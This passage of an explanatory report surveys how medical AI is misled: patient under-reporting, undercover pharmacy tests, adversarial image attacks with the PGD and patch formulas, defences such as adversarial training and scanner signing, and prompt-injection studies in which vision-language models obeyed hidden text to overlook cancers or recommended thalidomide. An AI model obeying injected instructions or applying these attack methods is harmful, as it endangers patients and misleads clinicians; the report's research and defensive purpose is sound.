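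The model's accuracy of 89% was lower than it would have been if it had always predicted survival, because only 4.5% of people in the data died within four years. Its AUROC of 0.86 shows that it could still distinguish higher from lower risk. Liu tested only one prediction task on survey data, and a clinical system trained on patients' records might be more fragile or less.

### Information lost without any intent to deceive

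Patients may give software less information than they would give a doctor, even when they have nothing to gain. A study in *Nature Health*, led by Wilfried Kunde and Moritz Reis, asked 500 people to write simulated reports about unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their reports, and others expected an AI chatbot to read them. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about a tenth shorter than the average of 255.6 for the doctor.

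The reports for the chatbot were shorter, which could just mean they had fewer pleasantries, but they were also less suitable for judging how urgently the writer needed care. The researchers found the same effect among participants who really had the symptoms at the time.

Kunde suggests that many people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and overlook what is individual about their case. People might also report less because they doubt its diagnostic ability or worry about privacy. This was honest under-reporting rather than manipulation, since the participants were not seeking a prescription or an appointment.

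The result means that a comparison of software with clinicians that gives both the same written case does not account for information that patients would tell the clinician but not the software. The result also means that a service should not treat a short or vague report as evidence of dishonesty.

The researchers recommend that chatbots ask for missing details and show users examples of good descriptions. Many systems still ask too few questions. Dubois gave ChatGPT two invented complaints, hand pain and a severe headache, and it responded with lists of advice but never asked a question. This was one doctor's informal test, but *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents that deal directly with patients. The agents often treated requests such as repeat prescriptions as routine administration and asked no clinical questions, even when the patient's medication was complicated.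 The strongest base models passed 76% to 88% of the triage assessments, and the weakest passed about 32%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety assessments but only 36% of the triage assessments.

Follow-up questions should help most with honest omissions, because a patient who forgot a symptom may remember it when somebody names it. A patient determined to hide a seizure can deny it again.

### How well clinicians detect feigned illness

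People are generally poor at recognising lies from what someone says and how they say it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised only 47% of the lies. Most of the judges were not clinicians, and few of the lies concerned symptoms, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a doctor could detect lies in conversation. A doctor can also examine the patient, order tests and read old records.

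Psychologists therefore use validity tests to look for evidence of feigning in a person's answers. In one design, a person sees 50 pictures and then has to pick each of them out from a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 18 or fewer correctly is about 3%, so a score that low suggests that the person recognised the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones. Few people who feign memory loss score this low, so testers set the pass mark much higher, at a level that most people with real memory problems can reach. Other tests include questions about rare or implausible symptoms that feigners tend to endorse.

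*Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing* (Sollman and Berry, 2011) pooled studies of several tests of the first design. On average, the tests caught about 69% of people who were feigning and cleared about 90% of those who were not. This is much better than judging from conversation, but it still leads to many false accusations where feigning is uncommon. If 15% of the people tested were feigning, the lower estimate cited by *MedDialBench*, only about 55% of those who failed would be feigning. If 50% were feigning, that share would rise to about 87%.

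These tests mainly detect feigned memory and thinking problems. Questions about a headache or nausea have no correct answer for the patient to deliberately get wrong, and tests for feigned illness are little use against a driver who is hiding a real one. So for many false histories, a clinician without outside information may have only a small advantage over a chatbot.

### Tests of prescribing services

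Journalists and consumer groups have tested online pharmacies by lying to them. A clinician makes the final decision in most of these services, so the results are evidence about remote prescribing by people rather than about autonomous AI.

In 2026, the UK consumer organisation Which? sent an undercover researcher to buy weight-loss injections. The injections are licensed for people with obesity and for overweight people who also have a related condition. The researcher gave their real weight, which was in the overweight range, but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure and gave a fake address for a family doctor. Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy and Zava sent the drugs without checking. Boots, Numan, Morrisons and Pharmacy2U refused a consultation without genuine details of a family doctor. Simple Online Pharmacy and MyJuniper missed the fake address but demanded proof of high blood pressure.

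The lie may not have mattered at every pharmacy that supplied the drugs. Voy told Which? that it prescribes to anyone with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 25, even without a related condition. It also argued that the regulator's guidance does not require pharmacies to verify every piece of information, according to P3 Pharmacy's *Investigation finds online pharmacies sold weight loss jabs based on false information*. Zava said it relies on patients' honesty and that its terms describe lying to obtain a prescription as a criminal offence. Superdrug said its doctors had applied clinical judgement to the information the patient provided.

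Which?'s *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately* describes an earlier test with a different result. A researcher gave seven online pharmacies a false name, a false weight and false details for a doctor. Asda and Superdrug refused outright, four others required identification or found that the name failed their checks, and only Zava posted the drug. Superdrug rejected a customer with a false weight and identity but later accepted one with a false blood pressure, so checking some of a patient's information may not catch false answers elsewhere.

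The UK regulator has tried to make it harder for patients to lie about their BMI. According to 1News' *'I'm shocked'* (2026), its guidance since February 2025 requires online pharmacies to verify a patient's BMI by video, in person or through another healthcare provider. The guidance does not change the eligibility threshold, so honest patients have to prove their weight but do not need a higher BMI to qualify.

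Pharmacies have not always enforced the rule well. STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* describes an ITV reporter who edited photographs of herself to look larger. Three companies approved her and sent prescriptions within a week. Others asked for a live video consultation or a photograph beside a scale, which made the edited pictures useless. The regulator said one photo was not enough and it had taken enforcement action against about 18 pharmacies.

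Utah's pilot with Doctronic is closer to autonomous prescribing. Its AI renews existing prescriptions, but in the first phase a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a painkiller dose. Mindgard used false regulatory updates rather than false symptoms, and it did not test the Utah pilot. Doctronic said its programmes exclude controlled substances such as that painkiller, whatever appears in the conversation.

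In the Doctronic pilot described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI has access to a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, so a patient would find it hard to invent an existing prescription. That record would not reveal a recent pregnancy, or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder that makes an antidepressant riskier. A full medical record might reveal both, but about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring such a record could exclude some of the people the service is meant to help. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but let them decline if they give a reason, although this would also let patients decline in order to hide a diagnosis.

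The Office proposed that the AI ask about warning signs, such as unusual bruising, before every refill of three drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding. Any "yes" would send the request to a doctor, so a patient who wants a quick refill would have a reason to answer "no". But the Office also wants current laboratory results on file before the drug is released, which the patient cannot supply by answering questions.

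## Altered medical images

Lying to a chatbot takes no technical skill, but misleading an image classifier can take software, access to the image file or the camera, and some knowledge of the model. A manipulator might add noise too faint for people to see, cover part of the image with a visible patch, or use a generative model to insert or erase a sign of disease. Faint noise doesn't visibly change the image, so a clinician looking at it could still make the right diagnosis. A convincing false tumour can mislead clinicians as well as software, as the altered CT scans described earlier did.

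### How a gradient-based attack works

A classifier's loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct diagnosis a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))]

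Here

- *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, starting from the original image *x*₀;
- *y* is the correct diagnosis, θ stands for the model's parameters, and *L* is the loss;
- ∇*L* is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter;
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 for brighter and −1 for darker;
- α is the size of the step;
- Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit.

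Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, the step size α is 0.005 and the limit ε is 0.02. If each step brightens the pixel, its value reaches 0.520 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.525, so the projection returns it to 0.520. The attack updates every pixel this way at once, so the final image may differ from the original almost everywhere, but no pixel changes by more than 2% of the brightness range.

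An attacker who wants a particular wrong diagnosis lowers the loss for that diagnosis instead. Both calculations require the model's parameters, so PGD is a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can run PGD on a substitute model and hope the altered image also misleads the real one, an effect called transfer.

PGD noise usually fits only the image it was made for. An adversarial patch works on many images, but people can see it. To design one, the attacker searches for the patch *p* that maximises the average of

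log Pr(target diagnosis | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))

over many images *x*, positions *l*, and rotations and sizes *t*. *A* is the operation that pastes the patch into the image. Because the average covers so many positions and angles, the finished patch does not need careful placement.

### The 2018 experiment

Finlayson and colleagues tried both methods on three classifiers they had built from ResNet-50, a standard network first trained on everyday photographs. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They ran PGD for 20 steps with ε at 0.02. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

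| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD noise, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD noise, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from natural images | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

With white-box noise, all three classifiers were wrong on every image. Their average confidence was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught the errors.

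As a control, Finlayson and colleagues made the natural patches from unaltered images that the classifier scored highest for the target diagnosis. These patches reduced accuracy much less than the adversarial patches did, so covering part of the image cannot explain most of the adversarial patches' effect.

The control, which pasted in part of another picture without any optimisation, made two of the three classifiers nearly useless. On chest X-rays, the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, and on skin photographs it fell to 0.482, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy on the X-rays understated the damage, falling by less than three points, probably because most of the X-rays were normal.

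For the transfer attacks, the researchers used a separately trained substitute model. The skin classifier was still wrong on 62% of the images with transferred noise. However, the substitute had the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the target, which a real attacker would have to know or guess.

### Transfer between different models

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested across seven architectures whether attacks made for one model also work on others. They used universal perturbations, which are faint noise patterns that an attacker computes once and adds to every image. One pattern made for Inception V3 changed that model's diagnosis for 81.7% of chest X-rays. On other architectures, patterns made for Inception V3 changed only about 10% of diagnoses from chest X-rays and 2% from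 retinal scans, but about 45% from skin photographs.

An attacker may not need medical images to make a universal pattern. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns computed from ordinary photographs changed about 80% of skin diagnoses and 50% of chest X-ray diagnoses. Using ordinary photographs makes the attack easier to prepare, but a pattern computed on one model may still fail on another.

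Newer work shows much stronger transfer. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked foundation models (large networks that developers adapt to many tasks) for microscope images of tissue. They used 900 images and about 13 minutes of computing to make a single pattern from one model, UNI2-h. The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine tissue types from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also lowered the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%, and it worked on two models with a different kind of architecture.

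Hirano and colleagues designed their attack to increase errors in one model's final output, while Wang and colleagues designed theirs to make the model's internal representation of each altered image as different as possible from that of the original. Wang and colleagues also randomly masked parts of the calculation so that the pattern would depend less on one model. Transfer to other models was weaker when they left out these measures or targeted the final output instead. Their pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 brightness levels, about 8% of the range if the images had the usual 256 levels.

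These results come mostly from small squares of tissue, with a simple classifier added to each foundation model. The effect was smaller on SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though the researchers had made that pattern with SlideChat's own image encoder.

### Redrawing an X-ray with a diffusion model

Generative models can alter an image without adding a layer of noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion, which produces images by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt. The program converts an X-ray into a compressed form, adds noise and reconstructs the image. It then adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until the classifier mislabels the reconstructed X-ray, without changing the diffusion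 model or the classifier.

The researchers tested three classifiers on one disease, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and on several diseases at once. The table gives the AUROC for unaltered X-rays and for two of the attacks.

| Task and classifier | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disease, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| One disease, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
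| One disease, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
| Several diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| Several diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Several diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

Pal and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that their diffusion attack does more damage than the standard ones, because their version of PGD, one of those standard attacks, appears to have been weak. It hardly affected two of the one-disease classifiers, whereas PGD reduced every AUROC to zero in the 2018 experiment.

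The clinician evaluation is more informative. In the one-disease test, a clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, so the attack usually changed the software's output without changing the visible evidence. In the test with several diseases, the interpretation stayed the same for only 73.8%. For the other 26.2%, the redrawing may have changed the apparent disease, so a classifier that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. The evaluation seems to have involved only one clinician, and Pal and colleagues call for evaluation by several radiologists. They also had full access to the classifiers and did not test whether the attack transfers to others.

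### Whether ordinary artefacts are as dangerous

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet classifier on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then tested it on 150 more. A one-step white-box attack with ε at 0.021 reduced its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They argue that clinical AI may already be operating in its "adversarial danger zone" even without an attacker, because scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission faults can change pixels by similar amounts.

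The smallest change tested was 0.021, which is not a threshold for failure. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.0%, when the change was twice as large. Accuracy against a determined attacker may also be lower than 62.0%, because a single-step attack is usually weaker than PGD.

A more basic problem with the comparison to ordinary artefacts is that two changes of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.021 in the direction that raises the total will raise it by 3,161. If shifts of the same size are made in random directions, most cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 8.

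That ratio is the square root of the number of values. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives a similar relation for more complex classifiers, including deep networks. Experiments on medical images are consistent with these results. In Hirano and colleagues' experiments, a universal pattern changed 81.7% of chest X-ray diagnoses, while a random pattern at least as large changed 2.4%. Wang and colleagues found that random noise within the same limit as their attack had a negligible effect.

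Real artefacts such as compression and blur, however, are not purely random, and some of the regular changes they make might happen to affect features the classifier relies on. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker can choose the worst change only from a random subset of directions. In the example above, an attacker who controlled a random 1% of the values could still change the total by about 32, four times as much as random noise across the whole image would.

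Ordinary artefacts can also greatly reduce a model's performance when they are large enough. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images with blur, compression, altered contrast and similar faults. For one set of microscope images, average accuracy across tissue types fell from 88.6% to 24.9%. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of non-adversarial change to several types of medical image. On questions about the images, performance dropped by less than 20% for the specialised medical models and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

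Gabriel and Yusuf are therefore right to worry about artefacts, but their attack does not show how much harm artefacts do. They could have tested this by compressing the same 150 X-rays or adding random noise of size 0.021. Blur may be a problem for this classifier, since accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, when they smoothed the attacked images as a defence. They report no result for smoothed images without the attack, so the smoothing alone may have caused much of that fall.

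### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the aim as finding parameters θ that minimise the average of

max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with no value of δ larger than ε.

The maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change δ to an image. That change is usually too hard to find exactly, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. It repeats both steps throughout training.

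Mouton and colleagues explain why adversarial training can make a model less accurate on unaltered images. They altered training images so that a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The labels would have looked like mistakes to a person, yet the new classifier reached 81.6% accuracy on unaltered pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. It must have learnt from faint patterns that people cannot interpret but that help predict the diagnosis. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns because an attacker can easily change them.

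In their tests on five sets of images, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. The largest loss was on the microscope images, where accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained models kept 57% to 74% accuracy, while ordinary models fell to almost zero. By the break-even formula given earlier, the ordinary model would make fewer errors on the microscope images unless more than about 14% to 18% of them were manipulated.

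The trained model was also more accurate on microscope images with ordinary faults, at 45.8% compared with 24.9% for the ordinary model. A hospital with poor equipment might therefore prefer it even if it expects no manipulation. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and Mouton and colleagues did not try the simpler remedy of training a model on the faults themselves.

A loss of accuracy on unaltered images may also be avoidable. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) started with networks that other researchers had made robust to attacks on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer to detect fractures in X-rays. Five robust models were right on 97.6% to 99.2% of unaltered X-rays and 69% to 87% of attacked ones. A standard model was right on 93.5% of unaltered X-rays and 0% of attacked ones. But the models had different architectures, so the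 robust ones may have been more accurate for reasons unrelated to their robustness training. The researchers also used only one kind of attack.

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training reduced attack success on skin images by 58%, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12%. This is weak evidence because the methods section describes corrupting the training data rather than attacking a finished model.

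The protection also depends on the attack. Hirano and colleagues retrained a model on images with universal patterns, then made a new pattern to attack the retrained model. Retraining reduced the share of diagnoses changed by the attack from 70.2% to 13.1% for retinal scans, but only from 92.2% to 82.1% for skin photographs. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, training with 75% adversarial samples raised the AUROC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to only 0.536. Adversarial training can make faint noise less effective, but it cannot help with a convincing false tumour, because a model that ignored the false tumour would probably ignore real ones too.

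### Signing images at the scanner

A hospital can check whether anyone has changed the image instead of making the classifier harder to mislead, for instance with the hash that Finlayson and colleagues propose. The hospital has to store the hash where the manipulator cannot replace it, because anyone can compute a new one for an altered file. A digital signature avoids this problem. The scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and the classifier's operator checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered image.

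Checking the scanner's signature detects faint noise, pasted patches and generated tumours equally well, if the manipulator added them after the scanner signed the image. Signing does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. But, like a hash alone, a signature cannot reveal that a picture shows the wrong patient or was taken through a patch on the lens. If a dishonest clinic owns the camera, the signing key must also be kept in hardware that its staff cannot open or copy.

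Routine processing also complicates the use of signatures, because hospitals compress images and remove patients' names, and either step would invalidate a signature that covers the whole file. Hospitals could keep the signed original for comparison, or let approved software sign each processed version, but an attacker could then target that software. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals use hundreds of different record systems with no shared way to verify files, so a common standard would take a great deal of cooperation.

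### Which attacks are practical in a hospital

The table compares the main alterations by what they require and how well the two defences work.

| Alteration | What the manipulator needs | Adversarial training | Signing at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise made for one stored image | Ability to change the file, and the model or a close substitute | Partial protection | Detects it |
| Universal pattern added to many stored images | The same, but only one calculation | Partial protection, varying by task | Detects it |
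| Tumour added to or erased from a stored scan | Ability to change the file, and a suitable generative model | No protection | Detects it |
| Patch on a camera lens | Access to the camera, and the model or a close substitute | Little, unless training included patches | Does not detect it |
| New photograph of a different patient | A second patient | No protection | Does not detect it |

A clinic that takes its own pictures can still deceive an insurer's model most easily by photographing a different patient. If identity checks led the clinic to add faint noise to its images instead, it would need a good substitute for the insurer's model to design that noise.

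Among the engineered attacks, Wang and colleagues' pattern is the most practical against a hospital that uses a foundation model to read its slides. An insider, or an outsider who had broken into the image archive, could add it to thousands of slides without seeing the classifier's parameters. It suits sabotage better than fraud because it spreads errors across several wrong answers instead of forcing a chosen one. Hirano and colleagues made universal patterns that forced a chosen diagnosis on more than 90% of chest X-rays, but those patterns did not transfer to other architectures.

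The diffusion attack is currently more useful to developers testing their own models than to attackers, since nobody has shown that it works without full access to the model. Wang and colleagues also suggest that someone could build a pattern into glass slides during manufacture, but they did not demonstrate this, and anyone with access to the image files would find it easier to alter them.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could put a patch on a camera lens so that the AI diagnoses every patient with the disease it screens for. They tested patches only by pasting them into digital images, and a real one would be visible in every photograph. The patch might work in an autonomous screening service where nobody looks at the photographs, but a technician who checked a few each day would probably notice it.

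Attacks on stored files are the ones hospitals can best prevent. Restricting who can change the image archive and digitally signing images before they reach it would block such attacks, whichever model the hospital uses. Clinics that photograph their own patients need a different check, such as comparing a sample of the photos with the patients.

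## False instructions and false facts in text, records and training data

A language model may process a referral letter, a discharge note, a web page and the words printed on a scan before it suggests a diagnosis. Anyone who can add a sentence to one of these can try to change the diagnosis without computing a noise pattern or knowing the model's parameters.

A sentence inserted into text or records the model reads may tell it what to do, which is prompt injection, or state something false that the model uses as evidence. Someone could also plant false text where developers collect training data.

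| Route | What the manipulator changes | Who may get a wrong answer | Would it still work if the model ignored every instruction in its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | A document or image in one case | That patient | No |
| False fact | A statement in a record | That patient, until someone corrects the record | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Text that developers train on | Anyone whose case involves the affected topic | Yes |

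### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

*The Model Knows Better* (2026), a test of defences for medical language models, divides an input into a record *r*, a question *q* and, in multiple-choice tasks, a set of answer options *O*. The attacker inserts text only into *r*. A conventional program can keep such parts separate. Well-designed database software, for example, sets the command before it inserts a patient's name, so a name that looks like a command has no effect.

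A language model has no such barrier. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the question and the record into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model then calculates

P(next token | instructions, *q*, *O*, *r*),

the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. Markers can show where the record begins, and training can make the model less likely to follow commands that appear there. But this is a learned tendency, and a command in *r* can still affect the output in the same way as one in *q*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* accordingly defines prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. Models that accept images have the same weakness, because they can also read text in a picture.

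### Hidden text and missed cancers

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether injected text could stop a model from reporting a cancer. They used images from 18 patients, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. Every image showed a highly suspicious lesion that laboratory examination had confirmed as malignant. In each of 594 attacks on four models, the text prompt, the image or the preceding image contained an instruction to overlook the lesion.

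| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Share of detectable lesions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It excludes lesions that a model missed without an attack, on the assumption that it would miss them again. Clusmann and colleagues report lower attack success rates, ranging from 33% to 67%, because they measure the increase in misses as a share of all images.

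Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with clear text and 14% with faint text. That 14% is well below the model's miss rate without injection, which suggests that chance has a large effect on results from 18 patients. The study included no healthy patients, so it could not show whether injected text would produce false diagnoses of cancer.

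Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, ran a similar test on newer models, also with 18 confirmed cancers. Injections succeeded in 38% of attempts on MedGemma, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. They suggest that MedGemma's medical training made it more resistant. A result from one medical model is weak evidence for that, and MedGemma may be worse at reading or following any embedded text.

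The researchers also tested faint image noise, which they designed on substitute models and then tried on the same four models. The noise succeeded in 44% of attempts on GPT-5, 37% on MedGemma, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable of the four to injected text but the second most resistant to noise, so a hospital could not predict one result from the other.

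### False readouts in surgical videos

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies. Some tasks were close to diagnosis, such as detecting bleeding or a polyp. Others concerned the operation itself, such as noticing a needle left in the abdomen or rating the surgeon's skill. The researchers either added a false statement to the text prompt or overlaid the video with a false readout that resembled the output of another detection system. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks.

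| Model | Unaltered | False statement in the prompt | Readout in the first frame only | Readout throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

A false readout in only the first of a 30-second clip's roughly 750 frames lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy by 31 points. Readouts falsely reporting no bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 42% on ten clips with bleeding, and readouts falsely reporting bleeding reduced it from 70% to 3% on ten clips without. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate under attack, at 77% on the clips with bleeding and 67% on those without, and its answers occasionally included a warning that the overlay did not match the video.

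Zhang and colleagues call these attacks prompt injection, but the added text mostly reported a false result instead of giving an instruction. A model that followed only its user's instructions could still have treated that result as evidence, so the experiment tested the effect of false facts as much as that of false instructions.

The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. These intermediate answers also became less accurate under attack, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the false text corrupts the model's perception of the scene. The results don't establish this, because the intermediate answers are also generated text, and the false text could have influenced them directly even if the model had processed the video normally.

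### Unsafe treatment advice

The highest success rates come from a study of treatment advice rather than diagnosis. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. Each scenario ran three times on each model, both with and without an injection, for a total of 216 dialogues. The injected text promoted red ginseng or a dangerous drug, such as thalidomide in pregnancy. For the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented guidelines or studies.

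With the injection, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. They were still recommending it two turns later in 75 dialogues. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time, while Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused to recommend thalidomide.

The paper reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues (91.7%) with the most harmful treatments. But it lists five such scenarios, or 45 dialogues, and its account of the failures implies 42 successes (93.3%). It appears to have swapped the figures for its two higher levels of harm, which hardly affects the conclusion.

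Lee and colleagues then tried a refined injection on larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five runs per model give an imprecise estimate, since even five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. But none of the three models recommended thalidomide without the injection, so it clearly had an effect.

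Unlike Clusmann and colleagues, who hid text in an image, Lee and colleagues assume that malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, changes the message before it reaches the model. The false instruction is therefore in the part of the input that the model is supposed to follow. Keeping the record separate from the question would not stop this attack, but securing the app or browser might.

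These four studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, so their rates are not estimates for the newest products. *The Model Knows Better*, from October 2026, is more recent and tested eight kinds of injection on five systems using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without a defence, the injections changed 22% to 29% of correct answers to the attacker's choice in the three systems that answered about 90% of unaltered questions correctly. The rate was 61% for the system that answered 81% correctly and 52% for the one that answered 83% correctly. More capable systems may therefore be harder to redirect, though five systems are too few to establish a trend.

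### False statements in an otherwise genuine record

A false recommendation in a discharge note can be harder to spot than an instruction to a computer, because it can look like the rest of the note. In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often language models accept false medical claims.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* tested 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs, using three kinds of text. The first was real hospital discharge notes, and physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each. The others were 140 false claims from online forums and a set of short simulated cases. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives the number of models as nine, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also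 gives 20.

HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models given neutrally worded prompts accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 runs (31.7%). The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts. One note contained invented advice to drink cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models did not flag it as unsafe.

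Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is true. The comparison does not establish this, because the hospital notes and forum posts contained different claims. One forum myth recommended rectal garlic, which is easier to reject than an invented instruction to avoid citrus before a laboratory test. The researchers would have had to put the same claims into both kinds of text to isolate the effect of style.

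They did vary the framing of each claim. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt attributed the claim to a senior doctor, and fell to 12% when it appealed to popularity. Acceptance varied much more between models: GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted about 64%. Medically trained models often did worse than general ones, which is a reason to doubt that medical training protected MedGemma in Shiroshima and Takemoto's test.

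The neutral prompts asked the models to look for incorrect medical information. A doctor who wants a summary or a diagnosis would not normally ask for that, so a model might pass on more false claims in ordinary use. However, a model that accepts a false recommendation about citrus would not necessarily change its diagnosis, and the study did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

It also tested false claims about medicine, which a model can compare with what it has learnt. A false fact about a patient is harder to catch. If someone falsely records that a patient once had a blood clot, a model can't detect this from medical knowledge alone, however good, and may draw a reasonable but wrong conclusion from it. A doctor who trusted the record could make the same mistake. The same problem arises when patients themselves say something false, but a note in a hospital record may seem more authoritative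 than a patient's word.

### Flawed reasoning from a clinician

Clinicians also add opinions to a case. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these opinions on 21 variants of eight models, using 61 published cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the reasoning included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version left it out and recommended tests or treatments that an inexperienced doctor might choose.

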